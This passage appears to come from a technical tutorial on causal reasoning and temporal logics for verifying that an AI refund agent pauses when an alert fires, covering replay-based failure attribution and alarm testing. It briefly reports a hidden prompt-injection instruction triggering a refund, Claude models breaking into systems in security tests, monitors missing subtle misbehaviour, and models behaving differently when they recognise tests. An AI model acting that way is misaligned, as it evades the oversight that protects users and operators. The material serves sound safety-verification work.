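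The automaton that describes a cause can also be enormous. In the worst case, its size grows exponentially with the number of states in the system and doubly exponentially with the size of the effect. Carelli and colleagues proved that some examples need automata this large, so a better algorithm can't avoid the problem. Ten yes-or-no variables can give a system 1,024 states, and an automaton with 2¹⁰²⁴ states is far too large for any computer to store. Real systems usually need much smaller automata than the worst case, but the method still suits small controllers better than large software.

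Work on the subject continues, most recently with *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026).

### Late actions and long delays

If the agent takes forty seconds to pause after an alert when the limit is thirty, the cause might be an action, such as starting another tool call, or a delay, such as the stop signal waiting too long in a queue. The 2024 paper on MITL violations covers both kinds of cause. MITL is a form of metric temporal logic, so it can express the shop's thirty-second rule. The systems the paper analyzes are timed automata, which are state machines with clocks.

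The paper's running example has two components that must never be in a critical section at the same time. Each stays inside for exactly three time units. The first enters at time 1 and the second at time 2, so they overlap. The analysis identifies four causes: the first component entered, the second component entered, the first did not wait longer, and the second did not wait longer.

Showing that the first component's entry is a cause by itself requires Halpern's device of holding facts fixed. At time 4 this component repeats the action it used to enter, and in the actual run this takes it out of the section. If we cancel only the first entry, the action at time 4 takes the component into the section while the second component is still there, and the rule is broken anyway. Under a simple counterfactual test, the first entry would therefore be a cause only in combination with something else.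 The paper's method holds the result of the action at time 4 fixed, so the component is still outside the section afterward and the first entry alone counts as a cause.

Each of the four causes is correct, but they don't tell a developer which component *should* have waited. That depends on the design.

### Counterfactuals as formulas

The methods above find causes by running an algorithm on a formula. It would also be useful to have formulas that make the causal claim themselves. Finkbeiner and Siber's 2023 logic, QPTLcf, adds Lewis's conditional □→ to a temporal logic somewhat stronger than LTL. An investigator could write

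◇B ∧ ◇A ∧ (¬◇B □→ ¬◇A),

meaning that there was an alert and a pause, and that without any alert there would have been no pause.

Lewis's definition had to be repaired first, because it assumes that any two worlds are comparable. Finkbeiner and Siber give the example of an elevator that keeps moving between the bottom and middle of three floors. The claim "if it had at some point gone up twice in a row, it would have been at the top two steps after the start" should be false, since the elevator could have gone up twice later on. But Lewis's definition only requires one suitable run, and the run where the elevator goes up twice immediately is not comparable to the run where it does so later, so the definition makes the claim true. Their new operator, "Universal Would", requires the consequence to hold along every line of alternatives. It agrees with Lewis's definition where all worlds are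 comparable.

Software can decide whether a QPTLcf formula is true of a trace that eventually repeats, given a finite description of the system. Finkbeiner and Siber also show how to express the definitions of Lewis, Halpern, and Coenen and colleagues in the logic, so that they can be compared exactly. However, a counterfactual can't appear inside a temporal operator or another counterfactual. For example, the logic can express "without the alert there would have been no pause" about one run, but not "at every moment, if there were an alert, the agent would pause".

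### Rewriting the shop's requirement

"An alert makes the agent pause" is about what happens when someone triggers the alert, so a logic with interventions is the natural choice. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) provides one, called CPLTL. It treats each equation in a causal model as a step in time, so a variable's current value depends on values one step earlier. An intervention must specify when it happens as well as what it changes. The formula [B(3)←1] ψ means ψ would be true if someone triggered the alert at step 3.

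One of their examples is a medicine that works only if a patient takes it on two consecutive days. A patient takes it on days 2, 4 and 5 and recovers on day 6. Adding a dose on day 1 would have brought recovery on day 3. (The paper puts the extra dose on day 0, but by its own equations that would change nothing.)

Reading equations as steps also allows loops. For example, an alert pauses the agent, and a pause stops the tool calls that set off alerts, so the two variables depend on each other. Most work on actual causes excludes such loops, because equations that refer to each other at a single moment may have several solutions or none. In CPLTL, each influence takes at least one step, so an alert affects the pause variable at a later step and the loop unrolls over time.

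With a deadline of one step, the shop's requirement could have two parts:

- **Response:** [B(n)←1] ○ⁿ(A ∨ ○A). If someone triggers an alert at step n, the agent is paused at that step or the next. This must hold for every n and every series of outside inputs.
- **Difference:** [B(n)←0] ○ⁿ¬(A ∨ ○A). If someone suppresses any alert at step n, the agent is not paused at that step or the next. This must hold for at least one n and one series of inputs.

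The difference part only has to hold somewhere, because the agent may have other good reasons to pause. Here is how the requirement compares with leads-to under the same deadline, checked on runs in which nobody interferes:

| System | Leads-to | Response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: an overload triggers the alert, which triggers the pause | true | true | true |
| Fork: an overload triggers both | true | false | true |
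| The alarm never goes off, and the agent would ignore it | true | false | true |
| The agent ignores alerts but pauses every other step | true | true | false |
| Alerts pause the agent, which also pauses hourly | true | true | true |

Leads-to is true in all five cases. The causal requirement is true only in the first and last, where alerts make the agent pause. The causal requirement also avoids the mistake in Telford and Johnson's "strong causality", which rejects the last system because of its hourly pauses.

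The response part amounts to checking a leads-to rule on a larger set of runs, including runs where someone has triggered an alert by hand. The difference part departs further from leads-to because it concerns what happens when there is no alert, a case in which leads-to requires nothing.

Checking a CPLTL formula takes time polynomial in the size of the input, but each check covers only one repeating series of outside inputs. The shop's requirement covers all such series, so checking it takes a further search or proof. The size of a time step also matters, as it does with logs. Gladyshev and colleagues show that a model whose clock runs in minutes and one whose clock runs in seconds can describe the same process only after rescaling, here by a factor of 60.

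### Requiring that someone can find out why

Some causal requirements concern people's knowledge. If the refund agent turns down a request, the shop may want the customer to know what would have changed the decision. Finkbeiner and Siber formalise such requirements in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) using YLTL, which combines LTL, counterfactuals and a knowledge operator K. A participant knows something if it is true in every run that fits what the participant has observed so far.

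Finkbeiner and Siber use a hiring system as their example. In each round, an applicant chooses a job to apply for and a recruiter privately chooses which job to fill. Each also has a value for gender, and the applicant gets an offer if both job and gender match. One version of the system shows the recruiter's preference to the applicant afterwards, and the other keeps it hidden. The requirement, which they call internal counterfactual explainability, is that whenever there is no offer, the applicant knows of a particular combination of attributes that might have led to one.

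Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT when the recruiter wants a woman in sales. If she sees the preference afterwards, she knows that applying for sales would have worked. If she doesn't, her observations also fit a run in which the recruiter wanted an accountant, so there is no combination that she knows would have worked. She knows only that *some* combination would have, which satisfies a weaker version of the requirement. She can't guarantee an offer in either system, because she has to choose without knowing the preference.

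Finkbeiner and Siber's logic can also restrict which changes count. An applicant can't usually act on "you would have got the job if you were a man", so the logic lets each participant have a separate measure of closeness that rules such changes out. A more general requirement accepts explanations the applicant can't act on, such as the recruiter having a different preference.

For the refund agent, the same pattern gives

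□(refused → (K(c₁ ◇→ paid) ∨ K(c₂ ◇→ paid) ∨ …)),

where c₁, c₂ and so on are changes that the customer could make, such as using the original card, and C ◇→ E means that E might have been true if C had been. Unlike QPTLcf, YLTL allows counterfactuals under □, so the requirement covers every refusal. No single trace can show whether a system meets it, because knowledge depends on other runs that look the same to the customer.

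The formula has two drawbacks for the shop. It treats thieves and customers alike, so a thief would also learn how to get the next refund through. K also describes what a participant with a perfect memory and a full understanding of the system could work out. Most customers have less than that, so a system could meet the formal requirement and still leave everyone puzzled.

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that software can check any YLTL formula on a system with finitely many states. Their method has non-elementary complexity, so each further layer of nested counterfactuals or knowledge operators can add another exponential. They expect useful requirements to have only a few layers.

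### Which variables may change?

All of these methods need a system description from which alternative runs can be generated. An observed trace is not enough, because it doesn't show what would have happened under other inputs.

The trace-based definitions are also limited because they change only inputs. This didn't matter in the example with two alerts, because the alerts were inputs sent by a separate program. In the chain and the fork, however, the only input is the overload, and the system produces the alert itself. Temporal causality depends only on the system's traces, which are the same for the chain and the fork, so it gives the same result for both, that the overload caused the pause. This is true, but the shop can't learn from it whether the alarm works.

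QPTLcf has the same problem if its alternatives include only the system's normal runs. In the fork, every normal run without an alert also lacks the overload, so the formula above wrongly makes the alert a cause of the pause. Finkbeiner and Siber acknowledge that, under this version of Lewis's definition, an earlier effect of a common cause can qualify as a cause of a later effect.

The remedy is to build the intervention into the model. Suppose the engineer adds a switch that suppresses alerts, treats the switch as an input, and leaves it off in the observed run. After an overload at position 0 and a pause at position 2, the causes are:

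| Inputs in the model | Cause of the pause in the chain | Cause of the pause in the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | overload at 0 | overload at 0 |
| Overload and switch | overload at 0, and switch off at 1 | overload at 0 |

The two systems now differ, because turning on the switch would have prevented the pause only in the chain. Finkbeiner and Siber use extra variables like this switch to express Halpern's definition in QPTLcf. In CPLTL, the engineer can intervene on internal variables without adding switches.

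However, to write the equations for the chain, the engineer must already know that the pause depends on the alert and not directly on the overload. Gladyshev and colleagues explicitly assume that the causal model is a complete representation of reality, with steps short enough to separate causes from effects. Engineers can use the logic to work out the consequences of the causal links in a large design, but not to find out whether the real system has those links.

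### When the agent contains a neural network

This assumption is often reasonable for the software around a language model, because an engineer can read the code. A language model is also a set of equations that anyone with its weights can run, but it has billions of weights, and there is no known way to reduce them to a small, accurate model of when the agent pauses. The shop may not even have the weights if it rents the model from a provider.

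An analysis can avoid modelling the language model by allowing it any behaviour, including continuing after the alert without pausing. Temporal causality requires every run with the observed inputs to have the effect. Since some runs with the same alert have no pause, the alert can't be a cause of the pause.

Another way is to treat each of the model's tool calls as an input. The closest run without the alert then has the same tool calls as the actual run, since altering them would count as a further change. The analysis treats the alert and the tool calls as unrelated inputs, so if the model stopped calling tools because it read the alert, the analysis will miss this.

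Treating tool calls as inputs works for a causal claim about the surrounding software. Suppose a gate rejects payments after an alert until a reviewer releases the agent. An alert goes off, the agent requests a payment, and no payment goes out. In the closest run without the alert, the agent makes the same request and the gate lets it through. The alert, together with the lack of a reviewer's release, therefore caused the gate to reject the payment. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the language model works, provided every payment must go through the gate.

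Engineers can test whether an alert makes the *model* pause by saving everything the model had read up to the alert, deleting the alert, and running the model again. This needs no equations, because the real model produces the alternative run. But each rerun tests only one alternative, whereas the definitions cover every closer trace. The model may also respond differently to the same text on different runs, so a pause that disappears after the alert is deleted might have disappeared even with the alert in place.

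## How can causes be tested when an agent's behaviour is partly random?

A language model usually chooses each piece of text at random, using probabilities it calculates from everything it has read. The refund agent may therefore pause after an alert in one run and keep working in another, even if the two runs were identical up to that point. A rule that every alert leads to a pause within thirty seconds doesn't allow for this variation. Suppose the agent pauses in time after 99% of alerts, independently each time. Its chance of pausing in time after every alert is 37% for 100 alerts and less than 1% for 500. Almost any long log would therefore violate the rule, whether the agent missed 1% of its alerts or half of them.

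### Leads-to with a probability

Probabilistic temporal logics let a rule state how likely the response must be. In 2009, Kleinberg and Mishra, in *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures*, used a form of leads-to that we can write as

c ⇝ e, within t₁ to t₂ steps, with probability at least p.

This means that whenever c holds, e follows between t₁ and t₂ steps later with probability at least p. Kleinberg and Mishra use the warning "smoking kills", which gives neither a time nor a probability, to illustrate why both matter. Smokers might react very differently to "kills within 10 years" and "kills in 90 years".

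The formula is true or false of a Markov chain, the kind of model ProbGuard learns, not of a single trace. The probability must be at least p in every state where c holds, not just on average. Suppose p is 95%, and the agent pauses after every alert about a small refund but after only 80% of alerts about large ones. If the model's states record the size of the refund, the formula is false, however rare large refunds are. A log gives only estimates of these probabilities.

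Adding a probability to the rule doesn't make it causal, because the rule can still hold when an overload triggers both the alert and the pause, and the alert doesn't cause the pause.

### Looking for causes in a log

Kleinberg and Mishra wanted to find causes in records of systems on which nobody had intervened. They call c a candidate cause ("prima facie cause") of e if:

1. c has some chance of occurring.
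2. After c, e follows at least one step later with probability at least p.
3. From the start of the run, the probability of e is less than p.

c comes before e and makes e more likely. If the agent also pauses every hour, the shop has to check for pauses within a short window, such as a minute.

Suppose the shop's log covers 1,000 separate occasions, some with an overload, an alert or both. The system is a fork with some randomness added:

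| Situation | Occasions | Followed by a pause within a minute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload and alert | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Overload, no alert | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Alert, no overload | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Neither | 750 | 30 | 4% |

A pause follows on 192 of the 1,000 occasions, or 19%. It follows 122 of the 200 alerts (61%) and 160 of the 200 overloads (80%). Both rates are above 19%, so alerts and overloads are both candidate causes, although the alert has no effect on pausing.

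The next step compares each candidate c with every other candidate x. It calculates how much difference c makes when x is present:

ε_x(c, e) = P(e | c and x) − P(e | not c, and x).

When there is an overload, a pause follows 80% of the time with or without an alert, so the alert makes no difference. When there is an alert, a pause follows 80% of the time with an overload and 4% without, so the overload makes a difference of 76 percentage points. Kleinberg and Mishra average each candidate's differences over the other candidates. (Their printed formula also counts the candidate being tested when dividing, which shrinks every average for the same effect by the same factor.) With only two candidates here, the average is 0 for the alert and 76 percentage points for the overload, so the alert is eliminated as a candidate.

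This works only because the log contains overloads without alerts. In the earlier version of the fork, every overload triggered an alert, so there would be nothing to compare.

The average is a compromise between two older proposals. The philosopher Patrick Suppes rejected a candidate cause if any single earlier event explained the effect just as well. Ellery Eells compared each candidate across every combination of the other relevant factors, but 20 yes-or-no factors already give more than a million combinations. Kleinberg and Mishra consider the other factors one at a time and don't reject a candidate because of a single one.

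However, this can also make a false candidate look more like a cause. Suppose 100 of the occasions involve large refunds, and a pause follows 12 of the 20 with an alert and 8 of the 80 without one. A pause then follows 20% of large refunds, slightly above the 19% for all occasions, so "large refund" becomes a third candidate. Among large refunds, the alert seems to raise the chance of a pause by 50 percentage points, from 10% to 60%, because large refunds with an alert usually also have an overload. The alert's average therefore rises from 0 to 25 points. That is still far below the overload's average, but more candidates like "large refund" would raise it further.

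### Testing thousands of candidates

A log with 1,000 variables has almost a million ordered pairs to test, and many will look strong by chance. To filter these out, Kleinberg and Mishra assume that most candidates aren't real causes. They convert each candidate's average into a score, the number of standard deviations from the mean, then plot the scores in a histogram and fit a bell curve to the bulk of it. The curve estimates how many false candidates to expect at each score. If it predicts 2 false candidates at some score and the histogram shows 200 candidates there, about 1% of those 200 are probably false. They suggest keeping candidates only where this percentage is below a threshold such as 1%.

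The method was first tested on simulated neurons whose real connections were known. Each data set contained 100,000 firings, and a neuron could trigger another one 20 to 40 time units later. Of the 641 candidates in one tree-shaped network, only the ten real connections scored above three standard deviations. Seven others also had an estimated false-discovery rate of zero, so the 1% threshold alone would have accepted them.

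Across all the simulated data, 0.9% of the method's discoveries were false. The figure was 51% for Granger causality, which tests whether one time series helps predict another, and 96% for the PC algorithm, which builds a causal graph from statistical independences.

A second test used the activity of 2,846 genes over the malaria parasite's 48-hour cycle in blood cells. Kleinberg and Mishra found thousands of significant relationships using a curve fitted to the data, whereas the standard bell curve would have given very few. They suggest that many of the thousands could be backup mechanisms. Nobody knew the true causal structure, so the test can't show whether they were right.

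Hidden common causes are a more serious problem. If the shop's log didn't record overloads, the shop could compare the alert only with the size of the refund, and the alert's average would rise to 50 points. The shop would wrongly conclude that alerts make the agent pause, and a log ten times as long would only make it more confident. Kleinberg and Mishra point out that methods based on causal graphs often assume that the data include every common cause. Their own method doesn't use such graphs, but it can't compare the alert with an unrecorded cause. They describe the surviving candidates only as "significant", and don't claim that all of them are genuine causes.

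The method also assumes that causal relations stay the same throughout the record. If the shop's provider updates the language model halfway through, the log mixes the behaviour of two different agents.

### A new run or the same run?

Kleinberg and Mishra's method concerns general causation, and they leave causation on a particular occasion as an open problem. *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes* (Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti, 2025) addresses causation on particular occasions with a logic called PCFTL. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent chooses an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and interventions in PCFTL usually replace one policy with another.

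The main formula, I@t.P≥p(φ), means that φ would hold with probability at least p if intervention I had been made t steps ago. If t is 0, the formula describes what would happen if we changed the policy now, with new random draws. If t is greater than 0, it describes what would have happened in this run under the other policy, with the same random draws.

Kazemi and colleagues explain "the same luck" with a robot whose new position is the sum of its old position, its intended move and a random push. The robot must stay out of the region where the first coordinate is at least 1 and the second is at least 2.

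| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed position | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.8, 1.75) | (1.3, 2.1) |
| Random push | – | (0.1, −0.5) | (−0.3, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.35) |
| Position under the other policy | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0.8, 1.25) | (0.9, 1.4) |

The robot ended up in the unsafe region. Nobody observed the pushes directly, but each push equals the new position minus the old position and the intended move. If the robot had received the same pushes but made the other policy's moves, it would have stayed safe.

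Running new simulations with the other policy wouldn't answer this question. If the observed run was rare, they would seldom reproduce the circumstances that led to it, as Kazemi and Paoletti (2022) explain in an earlier version of the paper.

Subtraction doesn't work when the next state is one of several separate options. In that case, PCFTL gives each option a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, and the option with the highest score occurs. The random numbers come from a distribution that makes each option occur with its given probability. To reconstruct the random numbers behind an observed run, the software draws many sets and discards those that would have produced a different run. It then applies the other policy with the remaining sets.

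Suppose a light changes 90% of the time when someone presses the switch and 10% of the time when nobody does. In one run, the light was on and went off without anyone pressing the switch. If someone pressed the switch in a new run, the light would have a 90% chance of going off, but PCFTL gives a 100% chance that it would have gone off in the original run if someone had pressed the switch. PCFTL keeps the random factors from that run, and since they turned the light off when that was unlikely, they would also have done so when it was likely.

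That answer depends on an assumption about how chance works, because, as Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge, a model's probabilities don't determine a unique counterfactual. Suppose that in some situation the refund agent pauses 60% of the time with an alert and 40% of the time without one. In one run there was an alert and the agent paused. Would it have paused without the alert? If all the random factors that make it pause without an alert also make it pause with one, the probability that it would have paused is 40/60, or 67%, which is what PCFTL's method gives. But if it pauses without an alert only under random factors that stop it pausing with one, it would not have paused. Rerunning the agent can't show which is right, because both possibilities produce the same 60% and 40%.

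The case studies use small grid worlds. In the first, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid has ten steps to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region, and the environment sometimes moves it at random. Kazemi and colleagues recorded runs under a deliberately poor policy and asked how an optimal policy would have done under the same randomness. The optimal policy would have succeeded more often, but the improvement would have been smaller if it had taken over one step later.

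They also tested four 6 × 6 worlds with tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door. They trained one policy for 10 million steps and another for only 200. The well-trained policy passed a 90% success threshold in every test, and the counterfactual versions of its runs under the other policy failed it. Each answer took at most 125 simulated runs, which shows that the calculation is practical for small models. However, the second policy was always likely to fail because it had so little training.

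### Replaying a language-model agent

No comparable table of probabilities exists for a language model, but engineers can run the model again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that returns to one step of a recorded run, changes it and reruns the agent from there many times. The user can force a different action, replace a tool's response, edit the agent's history or switch to another model. The tool can also simply resample the agent's action at that step to measure how much the outcome depended on it.

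Shah's example is another refund agent. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issued the refund only carried out the earlier decision, even though it is the obvious one to blame.

Redrawing one step at a time can also mislead, because everything after that step is redrawn too. Suppose the decision goes wrong half the time and the lookup has no influence on it. If the agent starts again from the lookup, it also makes the decision again, so half of the reruns avoid the bad refund, and the lookup seems to matter as much as the decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome by more than the statistical margin of error. But if the agent has a small chance of catching the mistake in a last check before it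 pays, enough reruns will make that effect statistically clear, and the rule will pick the check instead of the bad decision.

When a failure requires two mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible. For these cases, the tool calculates Shapley values from game theory, which average each step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial model where a failure required two bad steps, the values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one. Shah validated the method only on artificial models where the causes of failure were known in advance.

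### What has to stay the same

A replay tests the changed step only if nothing else changes. The model version must be the same, since running a newer version is itself an intervention. The model's random choices are harder to control. Even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model always choose the most probable text, a hosted model's output can vary. Shah attributes this to rounding in the model's arithmetic and to how many requests the provider processes together. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) sent a hosted model identical requests at a higher temperature with the same random seed. None of the four outputs they could compare matched the original. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls exactly.

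An agent's tools can be random too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls sometimes failed at random. They then restored each state with the original run's random seed and let a fixed program continue from there, with no language model involved. Of the 24 continuations, 9 differed from the original run when 5% of tool calls failed, and 20 differed when 20% failed. They differed because the seed restarted the sequence of random numbers, whereas the original run was already partway through it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position in the sequence, none of the continuations differed.

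The five copies of each restored state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the error. Checking only the final results would also have missed it, because the program retried failed calls until it succeeded. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend measuring how often an unedited replay matches the original run before drawing conclusions from an edited replay.

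If exact replay is impossible, the shop could continue the run 100 times with the alert and 100 times without it, then compare how often the agent pauses. This tests whether alerts make the agent pause in that situation, though it can't show whether the original pause would have happened without the alert.

The edited history also has to match the state of the world. If the shop deletes a mistaken payment from the agent's history but leaves the money missing from the account, the agent faces a situation that could never arise in practice. To find the full effect of the mistake, the shop has to restart the run from before the payment. A changed run may also call tools that the original never used, so recorded responses won't be enough.

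Controlled edits can reveal causes that a log would not show. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Since the words were identical, the change in apparent source must have caused the increase.

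### Which step caused the failure?

Developers often want to know which step to fix without running so many experiments. The best-known benchmark for this is Who&When, published by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues in 2025, which contains failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The task is to find the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition is counterfactual, but annotators chose the steps by reading the logs, not by correcting each step and rerunning the agents.

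Shah reports a best step-level accuracy of about 14% on this benchmark. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. In its system, a language model reads the log, then a small trained network scores each step from the model's internal activity. The paper compares this system with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from July 2026, and with CHIEF, which uses a language model to build a graph of how the steps depend on one another. The table shows how often each method's first choice was the labelled step.

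| Method | Who&When, automatically designed teams | Who&When, hand-designed teams | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log at once | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32% | 19% | 64% |
| CHIEF | 40% | 24% | – |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

On the original benchmark, the best method's answers are marked wrong more than half the time, but some of those answers may be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, and that earlier results were poor largely because the benchmarks accept only one.

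The labels in *Who&When Pro* (2026) have better causal support. *Who&When Pro* replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, injected one error and let the agents continue. It kept the 12,326 runs that failed and labelled each with its injected error. Each label therefore comes from an intervention, although agents vary randomly and might sometimes have failed without the error. The high scores also need some caution. Random guessing already gets 26%, which suggests many of the runs are short. ReCast trained on other runs from the same dataset, so it may have learned to recognise injected errors, which could look different from an agent's own mistakes.

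*AgenTracer* (2026) also used replays and injected faults to label its training data. Jin and colleagues report that the resulting model scored 37% and 21% on the two parts of Who&When. Although interventions helped to train both AgenTracer and ReCast, in use each reads a finished log and doesn't test its answer on the run it is explaining.

A simpler mistake when counting causes in logs is to ignore how often each cause was tested. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety benchmark in which agents encounter harmful instructions. About 85% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but so did the attacks in about 85% of the tasks they could classify, so the count doesn't show that this route is the most dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between the routes.

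*DoVer* (2025) tests its explanation of a failure by editing the plan or message at the suspected step and resuming the run to see whether the agents do better. This requires saved checkpoints, which took considerable engineering work to add, and language models still judge part of the result. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the suspected step was at fault, since a helpful hint might fix the run wherever it appears. REFLECT, a similar method, checks for this by also trying an irrelevant hint and a hint at the wrong step.

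Reading the log and rerunning the agent work well together. On one part of TraceElephant, another dataset of failed runs, ReCast ranked the labelled step first in only 36% of cases, but ranked it in the top five in 78%. A developer could test those five steps by rerunning the agent 20 times with each correction and 20 times unchanged. That would take 120 runs, and for the refund agent each would need a simulated payment system.

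## What can a leads-to rule contribute to a safety argument?

Rerunning an agent can explain a failure that has already happened. A safety argument usually has to deal with failures that haven't happened yet, and developers often start from a clean record. Suppose the refund shop has a year of logs covering 200,000 refunds. The agent paid no thieves, and the monitor reported no violation of "an alert leads to a pause". The shop might use this record to support any of three claims:

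| Claim | For the refund agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The harm did not occur | The agent paid no thieves this year | Complete records and a reliable way to recognise a theft |
| The safeguard prevented it | Without the alarm, the agent would have paid a thief this year | Attempts that the alarm stopped, and reasons to think they would otherwise have succeeded |
| The safeguard would prevent it | If the agent tried to pay a thief, the alarm would stop it | Tests in which the agent makes such an attempt, or a design argument that covers one |

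A clean log supports only the claim that the harm did not occur. If the agent never tried to pay a thief, the log would look the same whether or not the alarm worked.

Either of the two claims about the safeguard can also be true without the other. A seat belt would protect a driver in a crash, but it isn't the reason the driver is unhurt after a year without crashes. An alarm may have stopped every clumsy theft so far and still miss a careful one.

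A satisfied leads-to rule doesn't even show that no harm occurred, because a theft that sets off no alert doesn't violate the rule. To show that, the shop also has to know that it has looked everywhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

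Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of the wider search. This was probably the only practical way to read so many, but the reviewer can also be at fault. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing acknowledges that AI systems assessing other models have misbehaved, and that the company's monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

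To show that a safeguard prevented harm, the shop needs the counterfactual test from accident analysis, and knowing the design is sometimes enough to apply it. Ladkin's *Unfall-Analyse* describes an interlock that can start moving only when a program sets a particular bit. If the interlock moved, we can conclude that it would not have moved had the bit stayed unset. Similarly, a log can record that the shop's gate rejected a payment to a thief, but the shop can say that the gate prevented a theft only if it also knows that the bank would have accepted the payment.

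### When nothing has tested the rule

If the year's log contains no alerts, the formula □(B → ◇A) is vacuously true. It would still be true if someone had cut the wire between the alarm and the agent in January. A second year without alerts would therefore add no evidence that the agent responds to them.

Engineers who use model checkers have the same problem. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically about 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first checks of a new hardware design. In their experience, trivial truth always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

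Vacuity detection looks for parts of a formula that make no difference to the result. The checker replaces one part with whichever of "true" and "false" makes the formula harder to satisfy, then checks the formula again. If it still holds, that part played no role. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended the method to a broader class of formulas that includes LTL. The shop's rule has two parts to replace:

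| Replacement | The rule becomes | What it means if this also holds |
|---|---|---|
| A becomes false | □¬B | There are never any alerts |
| B becomes true | □◇A | Pauses keep coming, with or without alerts |

The check on A catches the unplugged alarm, and the check on B catches the agent that pauses every hour to save its work. Neither catches the fork, in which an overload triggers both the alert and the pause. After a single overload, the fork's trace contains an alert, and the pauses don't go on forever, so both replacements make the formula false. The rule therefore counts as non-vacuous, even though the alert has no effect on the agent.

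Some model checkers also produce an "interesting witness", a run in which the rule holds for a non-trivial reason. For the shop, this would be a run with an alert followed by a pause. A monitor can provide something similar by reporting the number of alerts with its verdict, such as "no violations in 412 alerts". If there were no alerts, the absence of violations is not evidence about the pause mechanism.

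### Triggering the alert on purpose

If real alerts are rare, the shop can trigger some itself during ordinary refunds and record whether the agent pauses within thirty seconds. These tests are interventions, so they can also reveal the fork, in which overload causes both the alert and the pause. In that case, a false alert without overload brings no pause.

Suppose the agent fails to pause after a fraction p of alerts. If the tests are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% standard rules out any failure rate that would make such a record less than 5% likely:

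(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05.

For n = 299, the formula rules out failure rates of 1% or more, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The limit is roughly 3/n.

| Successes in a row | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | above about 26% |
| 30 | above about 9.5% |
| 100 | above about 3% |
| 299 | above about 1% |
| 2,995 | above about 0.1% |

This means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would seldom have produced this record. The probability that the rate is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before testing.

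To rule out a 1% failure rate while allowing for one failure, the shop needs to plan for 473 tests instead of 299. If it repairs the fault that caused the failure, it has a different system and must start counting again.

A limit of 1% may not be good enough. If the failure rate is exactly 1% and 20 real thefts set off alerts in a year, the agent has about an 18% chance of ignoring at least one of those alerts.

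The calculation assumes that every test has the same chance of failure and that one result doesn't affect another. If the shop runs 299 tests on one afternoon with the same small refund, it has mostly tested one situation 299 times. The result also applies to real alerts only if they resemble the tests. For example, the queue may be empty during tests but full during an attack, and an update to the language model could change the failure rate.

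The shop should also check how often the agent pauses without an alert, which it can do by observing some ordinary thirty-second periods without triggering the alarm. If the agent pauses once an hour to save its work, only about 1 in 120 of these periods will include a pause, so coincidence can't explain a long series of successes. But if it saves every twenty seconds, it would pass every test even with the alarm disconnected.

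Triggering an alert tests only what happens after the alert. To test whether a theft triggers the alert, the shop has to stage a theft, for example by instructing a test agent to pay a fake thief. A model may behave differently if it recognises the test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Test awareness is less of a problem for a gate outside the model, because ordinary gate software treats a staged payment like any other.

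### From the specification to the requirement

The shop wants to keep money away from thieves, and no alarm or gate can guarantee that by itself. In *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000), Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave explain what else an argument needs. They distinguish the requirement, which describes what people want to be true in the world, from the specification, which describes what a machine must do where it meets the world. Environment knowledge connects the two by describing how the world behaves. The specification is adequate if

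specification ∧ environment knowledge → requirement.

In their example, a hospital wants a nurse to know when a patient's heart stops. The machine has a sensor for sounds from the patient's chest and a buzzer at the nurses' station. Its specification is that the buzzer goes off when the chest sounds fall below a threshold. To conclude that the requirement is met, the hospital also has to know that a stopped heart makes the sounds fall below that threshold, and that a nurse is always close enough to hear the buzzer.

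For the refund agent, we can treat the gate as the machine:

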